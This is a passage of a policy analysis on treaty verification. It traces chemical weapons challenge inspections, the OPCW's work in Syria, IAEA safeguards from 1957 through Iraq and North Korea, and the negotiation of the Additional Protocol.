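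Fear of retaliation is harder to assess. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, expected the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That seems too optimistic, because the voting rule that stops the accused state's friends from blocking a serious request would also protect a spiteful one. But fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Most of the governments worried about the serious allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war presumably have little to fear from a Sudanese request. Britain has urged Sudan to publish its own investigation rather than request an inspection itself. The Director-General said in March 2026 that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action on Sudan.

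The threat of inspection may deter some governments from cheating, but Syria is strong evidence against deterrence as a general explanation for why nobody has asked for an inspection. Greengarden cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government, most of them after Syria had joined the convention. Deterrence may still have worked elsewhere without anyone knowing, because a government that dropped a secret programme for fear of inspectors would be unlikely to announce it. Tucker reported that some officials and analysts worried the threat would lose credibility if nobody ever carried it out.

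A 2018 review from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, blamed the procedure itself, because a member state has to make the request, the council can block it and the target can refuse entry. The council's power to block is a weak reason because blocking needs so many votes, but the possibility of refusal is a real one.

A state also has the easier option of inviting the OPCW to its own territory for a technical assistance visit, in which experts collect or check samples and send them to independent laboratories. Britain did so after the nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury in 2018, and Ukraine has received three such visits. The experts never enter the accused state, so it can't obstruct them, but they also can't find a hidden factory there.

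A state can also ask the accused state for an explanation through the council. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had epibatidine, a poison first found in frogs, in his body when he died. They submitted a joint request for clarification on 5 March and Russia replied on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote again in May. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust such consultations before it can demand an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports its position, since the negotiators replaced a duty to consult first with the phrase "should, whenever possible".

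The best-supported reasons why no state has requested a challenge inspection seem to be the risk of exposing intelligence and the risk of an inconclusive result. The milder procedures make both risks easier to avoid. Rewriting Part X would not remove either one.

### Syria joins and declares too little

Syria joined the convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack that killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia pressed Syria to join in order to prevent them. Syria then declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons. On 27 September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site in the country. This legal right of access went beyond that of a challenge inspection, which has a 108-hour wait and rules on managed access.

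The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014 for destruction abroad. One inspector told the BBC that the team had removed or destroyed everything it knew about, but that all its information about the stockpile came from Syria. The Secretariat soon found gaps in Syria's declaration and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

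Chemical attacks in Syria continued, many with chlorine, which the country could lawfully possess for industry. In 2014 the OPCW created a fact-finding mission to establish whether attacks had taken place, but not who was responsible. Greengarden thinks the Secretariat wanted to avoid waiting for Syria to request an investigation of itself. The mission did much of the work that Part XI assigns to an inspection team, without a formal request under that part. The Executive Council adopted decisions on the mission's reports in February 2015 and on Syria's declaration in March 2016 (OPCW 2026).

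### The case for a challenge inspection in 2018

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to chemical weapons, including 76 at the Barzah research centre outside Damascus. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah instead, because if they knew enough to target particular buildings, they could have drawn a perimeter around them.

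OPCW teams had already visited Barzah, because the council had ordered inspections there twice a year from late 2016. They reported finding no listed chemicals and no forbidden activity. But Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds and let the inspectors in on 25 February. The inspectors did not see every area, although the council's decision called for access to every room. Under Part X, the wait would have been days instead of five weeks, inspectors would have watched the exits, and an American observer could have accompanied them.

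Greengarden also answers the usual objections. Victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks, so the accusers would not have had to reveal secret sources. Several countries could have signed the request together to spread the risk of retaliation. And at least 12 council members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, enough to prevent the council from blocking an inspection.

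The first argument against inspecting Barzah is that Syria might have refused access. Greengarden concedes this, and thinks a refusal would have badly damaged the whole procedure. Inspectors already had the right to visit every site under Resolution 2118, but they lacked Syria's cooperation. Barzah was also a doubtful choice of site, because its scientists said they worked on medicines, and chlorine found there would have proved little unless inspectors could tie it to an attack. Syria was at war, and the fact-finding team could not enter Douma until almost a week after arriving in the country. If an inspection had found nothing, Russia could have used the result to discredit the OPCW.

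Later discoveries partly support both sides. Syria did have a large undeclared programme, as suspected. But the OPCW now thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved, so inspecting one research centre would probably have missed most of the programme. An inspection request could still have forced Assad to choose between opening the site and openly breaking the convention.

### Naming the perpetrators

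Neither Part XI nor the fact-finding mission provided for naming the attacker. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW had named attackers in Syria, but its mandate ended in 2017. On 27 June 2018 the conference of members instructed the Secretariat to identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Unlike a change to Part X, this decision needed no ratification.

The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, but Syria did not let it into the country until February 2025, after Assad had fallen. The team therefore had to begin its work from outside, using witnesses, samples and documents. In response to the team's findings, the Executive Council told Syria in July 2020 to take corrective steps. Syria failed to do so, and in April 2021 the conference suspended some of its rights, including its vote. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds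 to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people.

The decision filled a gap in the annex, but mainly for Syria. In March 2026 the Director-General explained that it gave his staff no mandate to set up a similar system for any other country, and that the members would have to decide that case by case. Governments elsewhere can ask for expert help with their own investigations, an option Ukraine has been discussing with the OPCW. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded members that the Secretariat cannot open an investigation on its own initiative.

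The powers that OPCW members added by vote worked best where they did not depend on Syria's cooperation. A majority of members could tell OPCW investigators to draw conclusions about who was responsible for chemical attacks, but could not make Syria let the investigators into the country. Members could add these powers only because the convention had given them a standing body authorised to take such decisions.

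### Access after Assad

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The Director-General visited Damascus two months later, and in October 2025 the OPCW re-established a permanent presence there. By March 2026 its teams had visited 20 locations and collected 19 samples. The new authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. The Secretariat concluded that Assad's officials had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of the 2013 declaration.

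Inspections in Syria were difficult even though the new government wanted them. The government lacked money and expertise, and it did not fully control the Latakia region, where the OPCW expected to find evidence at several suspected sites. In August 2025 former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked Syria to guard them, but security problems delayed the visit until 27 January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that might have belonged to them. Syria promised to investigate.

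Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to add sites, munitions and materials, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), a monitoring group. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the required steps before its rights were restored, but SNHR says 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The members apparently preferred to reward Syria's cooperation before it was complete.

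Destruction resumed soon afterwards. In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), another state agency report, said that Syria had submitted about 100,000 documents on the old programme by mid-October. Inspectors had been right for 11 years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not show what was missing until the government changed.

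### How national law can narrow the rights

Treaty rights also depend on domestic law, because inspectors need legal permission to enter private property. Britain normally passes the necessary act before it ratifies a treaty. Many other states were slower, and Mathews notes that by March 2003 only 42 members, or 28 per cent, had reported laws covering all the key areas.

A national law can also take back part of what the government accepted in the treaty. According to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology, both houses of the US Congress approved a provision letting the president refuse a challenge inspection, but the bill containing it failed for other reasons. The 1998 implementing act gave the president this power for inspections that might threaten national security. US law also bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories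 abroad.

The convention gives the president no such right of refusal, so using it would break the treaty even though domestic law allows it. The limit on samples could matter more often, since analysis in several countries makes a disputed result harder to dismiss. Other governments can also cite the American exceptions when they want their own. Even if negotiators settle every clause before a treaty takes effect, a legislature can still reopen some of them.

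### Converted plants after ten years

The drafters deliberately left some questions for later, including how to check converted weapons factories once the inspectors' ten years of open access ended. The Executive Council would then decide on the nature of continued verification. Most members took this wording to mean that some checks would continue, but Russia opposed any. In 2012 they compromised on at least one more inspection of each plant, followed by five years of monitoring. The OPCW was still using these rules when it inspected converted plants in Russia and Iraq in the months before March 2026.

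John Walker worked on the convention for the British Foreign Office from 1985 to 2020, during both its negotiation and its implementation. In *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024), he concludes from this dispute that a treaty can't readily specify which checks will be needed more than ten years later, and can only empower one of its bodies to decide when the time comes. By then some governments may no longer see the need for checks that others still consider essential, as happened here.

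Walker is probably right about the details, but drafters can also choose what happens if the members fail to agree. The council had to agree on new measures for converted plants, which gave Russia room to bargain for weaker ones. Inspections of the Part IX plants, by contrast, were to start unless the members decided otherwise. They did start, and by 2025 they made up 65 per cent of all industry inspections.

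## Nuclear safeguards from 1957 to the discovery in Iraq

On paper, the IAEA's first inspectors had broader access than chemical weapons inspectors would get 40 years later. Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA's statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the materials or equipment under safeguards. Officials of the host country may accompany inspectors but may not delay them. The statute does not provide for perimeter talks or managed access. Over the next 14 years, governments put far more of the world's nuclear material under IAEA inspection but gave inspectors much less freedom of movement.

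### The price of nuclear aid

States could accept such broad access because it applied only to those that asked for it. Article XII covers projects that the IAEA assists and other arrangements whose parties request safeguards. A country that built a reactor with its own money and uranium had no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards.

Earlier plans had been more ambitious. Mayhew and colleagues recount that a board of American consultants warned in 1946 that inspections would not be an adequate safeguard if governments were otherwise free to run their own nuclear programmes. A UN commission then debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure, until the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949 and the commission stopped work. President Eisenhower revived the subject in 1953 by proposing an agency to promote peaceful nuclear technology.

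The IAEA statute treated inspected states more or less as customers. Its drafters expected members to hand over nuclear material to the agency, which would store it and supply it to others. The agency could make a customer deposit surplus plutonium, and could stop aid and take back its material if the customer broke the rules. This arrangement gave the agency much less power once the United States and other suppliers sold reactors and fuel directly. They wrote their own inspection terms and later asked the IAEA to take over the inspections.

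The agency's main rulebook for this work was INFCIRC/66, which dates from 1965. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1968 version. Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 apply to particular items. If a state imports a reactor on condition that it accepts inspections, the safeguards cover the reactor, its fuel and any plutonium it produces. Inspectors have no access to a second reactor next door that the state built itself. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind.

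The number of routine inspections under INFCIRC/66 depends on how much nuclear material a reactor holds, uses or could produce in a year, measured in effective kilograms. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and enriched uranium at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. So 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent count as 4 effective kilograms, and the same amount at 90 per cent counts as 81. A reactor with 4 effective kilograms can receive one routine inspection a year. If it has more than 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times.

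INFCIRC/66 also allows special inspections if a state's report suggests that one is needed or an unforeseen event requires immediate action. IAEA staff can decide to inspect and inform the Board of Governors afterwards. These inspections can cover only materials and facilities already under safeguards, but within those limits the power is stronger than the version that replaced it in most countries.

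### Article III, left blank

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT that left Article III, on inspections, blank because they could not agree on who would inspect Western Europe. West Germany and its neighbours already had a joint inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want a second one. The Soviet Union did not trust West Germany's allies to inspect West Germany.

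By January 1968 the two governments had found wording both could accept. Each non-nuclear-weapon state "undertakes to accept safeguards, as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated", as quoted at the start of the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. States could negotiate alone or as a group, which left room for Euratom. The treaty required talks to start within 180 days of its entry into force and agreements to take effect within 18 months after that. But it did not specify which buildings inspectors could enter or how much warning they had to give. Postponing those questions made it possible to finish the treaty, which is the best argument for settling the details of inspection afterwards.

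Once the NPT was in force, the IAEA's Board set up a committee, open to all member governments, to write the model agreement. It met from June 1970 to March 1971, and about 50 governments took part. West Germany and Japan pressed hardest for limits on inspectors, with support from Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. All five had or planned nuclear industries, and they feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that inspections would raise their costs but not those of their American and British competitors. The United States and Britain had tried to address the second concern in December 1967 by offering to open their civilian plants to the IAEA.

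West German researchers at Karlsruhe had developed an alternative to letting inspectors move freely through a plant. Instruments would measure nuclear material at a few points where it had to pass, so inspectors would need to see little else. West Germany got this idea into the NPT's preamble, and the committee made it a working rule.

The ban was already in force, but West Germany and Japan had only signed it. They did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976, when they knew what the inspections would involve. Other states were eager for them to join, so they had more power to bargain over the terms than a state already bound by the treaty. Governments in the chemical talks had accepted inspections to get a ban they wanted, whereas in the nuclear case the governments with the most to inspect could delay ratifying until the inspections suited them.

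### What INFCIRC/153 widened and narrowed

The committee's model, INFCIRC/153, covers all source and special fissionable material (in practice uranium, plutonium and thorium) in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whoever supplied it. A state could no longer open one reactor to inspectors and lawfully keep another closed. It must send the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, and the agency uses that report to build a national inventory.

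Inspectors' access within the state shrank. On routine inspections, they may go "only to the strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed for each facility, and may examine the accounting records. The table compares the three texts.

| | Statute, 1957 | INFCIRC/66, 1968 version | INFCIRC/153, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What safeguards cover | Projects and arrangements whose parties request them | Particular materials and facilities | All nuclear material in peaceful use in the state |
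| Routine access | All relevant places at all times | Safeguarded materials and facilities | Agreed strategic points and records |
| Ceiling on routine inspection of a large reactor | None | None above 60 effective kilograms | About 50 inspector-days a year, averaged over the state's reactors |
| Inspections beyond the routine | No separate procedure | The agency decides and informs its Board afterwards | The agency must first consult the state |

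INFCIRC/153 limits inspections of plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. The maximum number of inspector-days a year is 30 × √E, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. The limit is 600 days at 400 effective kilograms and 1,200 days at 1,600, so a plant with four times the material can receive only twice the inspection. The limit for any of these plants is at least a year and a half of one inspector's time. Because the limits depend on declared material, countries with large, open nuclear industries can receive far more inspection than a secretive country with two research reactors.

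States also gained more control over which inspectors came. The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there and must propose someone else if the state objects. The Board can step in only when repeated refusals impede inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state that does not respond is treated as having consented.

Inspectors kept one wider right of access for the early months of an agreement. Until the two sides have settled the strategic points, inspectors may visit any location where the initial report, or an inspection to check it, indicates that nuclear material is present.

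There were good reasons for much of this. Measuring material at fixed points costs less than searching buildings, and the model agreement provides for seals and cameras that keep watch between visits. Inspectors also had a lot of routine work. In 1992 the IAEA carried out 2,047 inspections with about 200 full-time inspectors, according to Dorn and Rolya's *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the IAEA*. The agency had 492 nuclear facilities and 321 other locations under safeguards. It usually gave between 24 hours' and a week's notice of routine visits, and sometimes gave none.

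### Small quantities protocols

Most states that joined the NPT had no reactor and hardly any nuclear material, and sending inspectors to all of them would have wasted money. In 1974 the IAEA standardised the small quantities protocol, a short addition to the safeguards agreement for such states. The protocol suspends many of the inspection and reporting requirements while it operates (VCDNP, 2022).

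To qualify, a state could have no nuclear material in a facility, and its total holdings had to stay within set limits, including 1 kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contains about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of that isotope in highly enriched uranium as enough for one weapon. A state would still need an enrichment plant to extract the isotope from natural uranium.

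More seriously, the original protocol excused the state from reporting its inventory, as the Arms Control Association notes. A state qualified because it had little nuclear material, but the protocol then removed the routine means of checking how much it had.

The Board decided in 2005 that the protocols were a weakness in the system. According to the IAEA, they were in force in 76 states at the time. Under the revised text, a state that has or plans a nuclear facility no longer qualifies for a protocol. States that still qualify must send an initial report and early design information for any new facility, and the IAEA may inspect. But the Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, because each protocol is part of an agreement between the IAEA and one state, and both must consent to any change.

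So the agency had to persuade the states one at a time, and replacing the original protocol has taken more than 20 years, although hardly anyone defends it. Saudi Arabia kept it while building a research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024. According to the IAEA summary, the agency still could not draw a safeguards conclusion that year for 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and all 15 were under the original text. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia changed their protocols between July 2024 and June 2025. In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged the remaining states to do the same.

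### Special inspections on paper

INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to inspect beyond the strategic points. Under paragraph 73, it may make a special inspection to check a state's report of an unusual event, such as a loss of material. It may also do so if it considers that its information, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate" for it to do its job. Special inspections can be extra visits to sites it already inspects or visits to new locations.

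Under paragraph 77, the IAEA and the state must consult at once, and the IAEA may then obtain access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the dispute can go to the Board and then to three arbitrators. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, paragraph 18 allows it to skip arbitration and call on the state to grant access without delay. If the state still refuses and the Board finds that it cannot rule out diversion, the Board may report the matter to the UN Security Council.

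The consultation requirement follows from the bargain of 1971, in which states gave up control over which materials the IAEA could check but wanted to keep control over where its inspectors could go. An unlimited power to visit other places would have made the restriction to strategic points meaningless. The IAEA also needs a majority vote of its Board to order access against a state's wishes, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead by default.

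For two decades the IAEA did not use special inspections to look for undeclared sites. Then came Iraq.

### What inspectors saw in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a large nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked a Soviet-built research reactor, a smaller French one, a fuel laboratory and a store. They were mainly concerned with the reactors' highly enriched uranium fuel, which contained enough uranium for at least one bomb. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors counted the fuel again and found all of it.

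Other buildings at Tuwaitha housed research on enriching uranium. Inspectors did not enter them because they contained no strategic points. Iraq's main technique was electromagnetic isotope separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve into its own collector. The United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it as too expensive. Few people expected anyone to try it again, and Iraq could make or buy much of the equipment without attracting attention.

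Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a copy at Ash Sharqat. It also developed gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and prepared a site at Al Atheer for work on the weapon itself. Gualtieri and colleagues describe a billion-dollar programme that depended on foreign technical help, materials and equipment, which Iraq obtained through a secret purchasing network. Iraq had its own uranium to feed into the plants, so it did not need to take any from the stocks the IAEA was counting.

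Iraq also misused a declared facility, the Soviet-built reactor that inspectors visited regularly. It irradiated undeclared uranium there and then separated a few grams of plutonium from it, far too little for a weapon.

### How the programme came to light

In April 1991, after its defeat, Iraq was ordered by the UN Security Council to declare its nuclear activities and let the IAEA, with help from a new UN commission, inspect any location. Iraq first claimed it had nothing to declare. It then declared the fuel the IAEA already knew about and a few other items, but left out the enrichment programme.

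Outside information revealed Iraq's secret enrichment work. An Iraqi defector described it to American officials. Laboratories in the United States found particles of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha during the Gulf crisis. Satellite photographs then showed Iraqi crews moving large round objects between sites. When inspectors tried to see these objects in June 1991, soldiers kept them out of one base for days, and the objects were gone by the time they got in.

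On 28 June a team arrived without warning at another base near Fallujah. Inspectors climbed a water tower and photographed a convoy of trucks leaving by a back gate. Others drove after it until Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The photographs showed parts of the enrichment magnets, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to the programme. Later that month the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement. In September another team in Baghdad seized documents about the weapon design. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi forces surrounded them in a car park for four days.

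Gualtieri and colleagues list the unusual help these inspectors had, including laboratory analysis of samples, experts who knew the enrichment process and an American U-2 spy plane. Bothe notes that many people assumed for years that the inspections in Iraq had failed, until it turned out that the inspectors had found everything there was.

Soon after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb from it by April 1991, between two IAEA visits. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the work. Iraq admitted the plan only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Inspectors correctly found every piece of fuel in place in November 1990, but Iraq was already preparing to take it. With visits six months apart, they might have discovered the theft only after Iraq had a weapon.

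### Was the law at fault, or the way the IAEA used it?

Much of the blame fell on the safeguards rules. Iraq's agreement confined routine inspections to strategic points and entitled the IAEA only to the minimum information it needed about declared plants. Under the standard terms of the time, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant to submit the design, so it could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. Uranium ore and the early stages of processing it were also outside the main accounting system. Gualtieri and colleagues point out that NPT safeguards were never designed to identify weapons work that used no safeguarded material, and that the IAEA needs information to direct its inspectors to a hidden site.

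The other reading is that the IAEA already had most of the legal power it needed. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. It does not limit this to declared material, and inspectors can visit additional locations through special inspections. On this view, the agency had itself narrowed its job to checking declarations. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace what they call the facility-level concept to the original design of the safeguards system, so the agency had carried over a habit from INFCIRC/66 that INFCIRC/153 did not justify.

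In June 1981, days after Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha, former IAEA inspector Roger Richter warned a US Senate committee that the agency in effect did accounting and did not look for secret operations. The agency's member governments seemed content with that. They held its budget almost flat from the mid-1980s, and the agency spent more than half of its inspection effort on Canada, Japan and West Germany.

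The Board took the second view once the programme was public. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the IAEA could use special inspections at undeclared locations, without amending any agreements. According to an IAEA report on Iran examined in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), the Board's position that paragraph 2 authorises and requires the agency to check for undeclared activities dates from the same year. But every safeguards agreement has two parties, and a state may dispute what the Board says it agreed to. Gualtieri and colleagues listed reinterpretation as one of several legal routes to stronger inspections, alongside using the statute directly and writing new model agreements.

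Which reading is better depends on the site. At Tuwaitha, inspectors spent years walking past buildings that they could have asked about, so the failure there looks mostly like one of practice. At Tarmiya, the main problem seems to have been a lack of information. When the air war began in January 1991, American planners had only two nuclear targets on their list, and inspectors later identified more than 20 nuclear sites in Iraq. The best-funded intelligence services in the world had missed most of the programme, so an agency with no right to wider information about Iraq's industry or imports could hardly have known where to request a special inspection. The IAEA had the legal power to request one, but the law gave it little of the information it needed to use that power, a gap that the Additional Protocol of 1997 would address.

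### Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993

The first special inspection after Iraq was easy because the government, like South Africa's, wanted to be believed. In 1992 Romania's new government told the IAEA that Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and asked for a special inspection to clear the matter up. The inspectors confirmed the violation, and the Board reported it to the Security Council for information only.

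North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but it held out until April 1992. Among other things, it wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea first. In its initial report, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at the plant at Yongbyon to test North Korea's declaration. Separated plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea had presented as coming from the same operation. North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had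 declared, and the CIA thought it might have enough for one or two weapons.

Inspectors could settle the question by examining the waste itself. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had covered with earth and trees. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked to visit them and, after consultations failed, formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unconnected to its nuclear programme.

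Blix then followed the steps in INFCIRC/153. He showed the Board the satellite photographs, and on 25 February it decided that access was essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement, by 28 votes to 2, and reported it to the Security Council. In May the council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. The country suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

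The IAEA's procedure worked as its drafters had intended, but North Korea still did not let the inspectors in. The case is evidence that the failure in Iraq was not only one of practice, since this time the agency had good information and used its powers promptly. It is weaker evidence that better wording would have helped. A challenge inspection would have put North Korea under a stricter deadline, but a government willing to leave the treaty could have refused that too.

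In October 1994 the United States agreed to help supply North Korea with two new reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The deal postponed full IAEA access until much of the construction was complete. It collapsed before then, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT for good. IAEA inspectors never examined the two waste sites. For at least 20 years after 1993 the agency did not formally demand another special inspection, even when Syria refused follow-up visits to places the agency suspected were linked to a reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007.

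## How the Additional Protocol was added after Iraq

Within months of the discovery in Iraq, Hans Blix was asking governments for more power. He told a US Senate committee in 1991 that the inspection system needed "sharper teeth", according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy. Blix wanted data on exports, access to places the IAEA had good reason to suspect, and a route to the UN Security Council. Most governments shared the aim. But the states he wanted to inspect more thoroughly had already signed their safeguards agreements, so the IAEA had to work out how it could lawfully obtain more information and access from them.

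### Three legal routes

Gualtieri and colleagues assessed the options in 1995, before the question was settled. The quickest was for the IAEA's Board to reinterpret existing agreements. INFCIRC/153 requires states to cooperate with inspectors, so the Board could tell them to approve inspectors faster, help with transport or hold a briefing before each visit. The instruction would apply at once to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Reinterpretation was hardest to justify for the most important changes, because wider declarations and routine visits to new kinds of places probably went beyond any power that states had recognised the Board as having. The IAEA could try these changes anyway and hope they would become precedent, but any state could object early that it had never agreed to them.

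A bolder proposal relied on the IAEA's statute, whose Article XII gives inspectors access to all relevant places at all times. The US government suggested that the Board could declare that no safeguards agreement takes away rights a state granted by ratifying the statute. On that reading, INFCIRC/153 had never confined inspectors to strategic points. Gualtieri and colleagues thought the statute's plain wording was the best argument for this reading, but the history is evidence against it. The IAEA had never used Article XII to go beyond a safeguards agreement, and West Germany and Japan had ratified the NPT only after they knew that INFCIRC/153 limited where inspectors could go. The article also gives the IAEA no clear right to demand new declarations, and even inspectors with access to all relevant places need information about where to look.

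The remaining option was to negotiate a new agreement to supplement the old ones. It could contain any power its parties were willing to grant, including inspections they could not refuse. But it would bind only the states that signed it, and a government planning to cheat has little reason to sign. Gualtieri and colleagues hoped that once many states had accepted the new terms, the IAEA could treat them as standard practice and apply them to less cooperative states as well. That seems optimistic, since a state that declines to sign has clearly shown that it does not consent.

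### Early design information

The Board began by reinterpreting the IAEA's existing rights. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections but added that these "should only occur on rare occasions". Germany and Belgium were openly disappointed that it did not mention information from national intelligence services.

The more practical change that month concerned new nuclear plants. Each safeguards agreement comes with a technical document called the Subsidiary Arrangements, and Code 3.1 of that document sets the deadline for a state to submit the design of a new facility. The old deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In practice the IAEA often had as little as 30 days, and by then the builders had covered details that inspectors needed to see.

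IAEA staff proposed that states report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The nuclear-weapon states that commented were in favour, but Germany, Canada, Cuba and Egypt doubted that anyone could tell so early which details were relevant, and India and Zaire thought the information too trivial to be worth collecting. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested sending the information in stages, and the Board adopted a version of this. Under modified Code 3.1, a state gives preliminary information when it decides to build. It completes a full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another on the finished design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. For a plant that takes five years to build, the first full questionnaire is due five years earlier than under the old rule.

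The Board "called upon" states to provide the information and asked them to adapt their Subsidiary Arrangements. The decision therefore did not add the right by itself. Each state still had to agree to the change, and Iran later tried to withdraw its agreement.

IAEA staff had less success with export reports. They first proposed that states report production, exports and imports of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors check whether the equipment had arrived and what the buyer was using it for. Canada, Japan and others objected to the cost or to the changes in national law. Developing countries disliked the suggested equipment list, which came from a group of supplier countries that most of them did not belong to. By February 1993 the proposal had shrunk to a voluntary scheme without inspections. It covered exports and imports of nuclear material, but only exports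 of listed equipment.

### Borrowing from the chemical convention

In February 1993, a month after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, the IAEA's staff gave the Board a paper on which of the convention's terms nuclear safeguards could adopt. They picked out wider access to places and records, easier sampling, automatic multiple-entry visas and inspectors' right to use their own communications equipment. They also liked the rule that a state accepts every approved inspector unless it objects.

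That April the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), whose members Blix had appointed as individual experts, went further and recommended that the IAEA design a procedure for investigating possible undeclared sites. It suggested drawing on the chemical convention's rules on challenge inspections (Part X). Gualtieri and colleagues based their whole comparison of the two treaties on this recommendation. They quote SAGSI's view that a state should never be able to refuse an inspection meant to resolve questions about undeclared activities.

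The United States backed SAGSI. India replied that the chemical convention was still very new, Algeria said it differed too much from nuclear safeguards, and Mexico said its legal framework belonged to another field. Germany worried that the IAEA would start to look like an international police force. India's objection was fair, because the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, only 16 days after the chemical convention took effect, so the nuclear negotiators had copied from an untested text.

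The Additional Protocol copies only parts of the chemical convention. Under the protocol, an inspector now counts as accepted if the state does not object within three months, compared with 30 days under the convention. Visas must be valid for at least one year instead of two. The protocol also includes managed access, but it omits the central feature of the convention's Part X, which is a right to enter any place in the country without the state being able to lawfully refuse.

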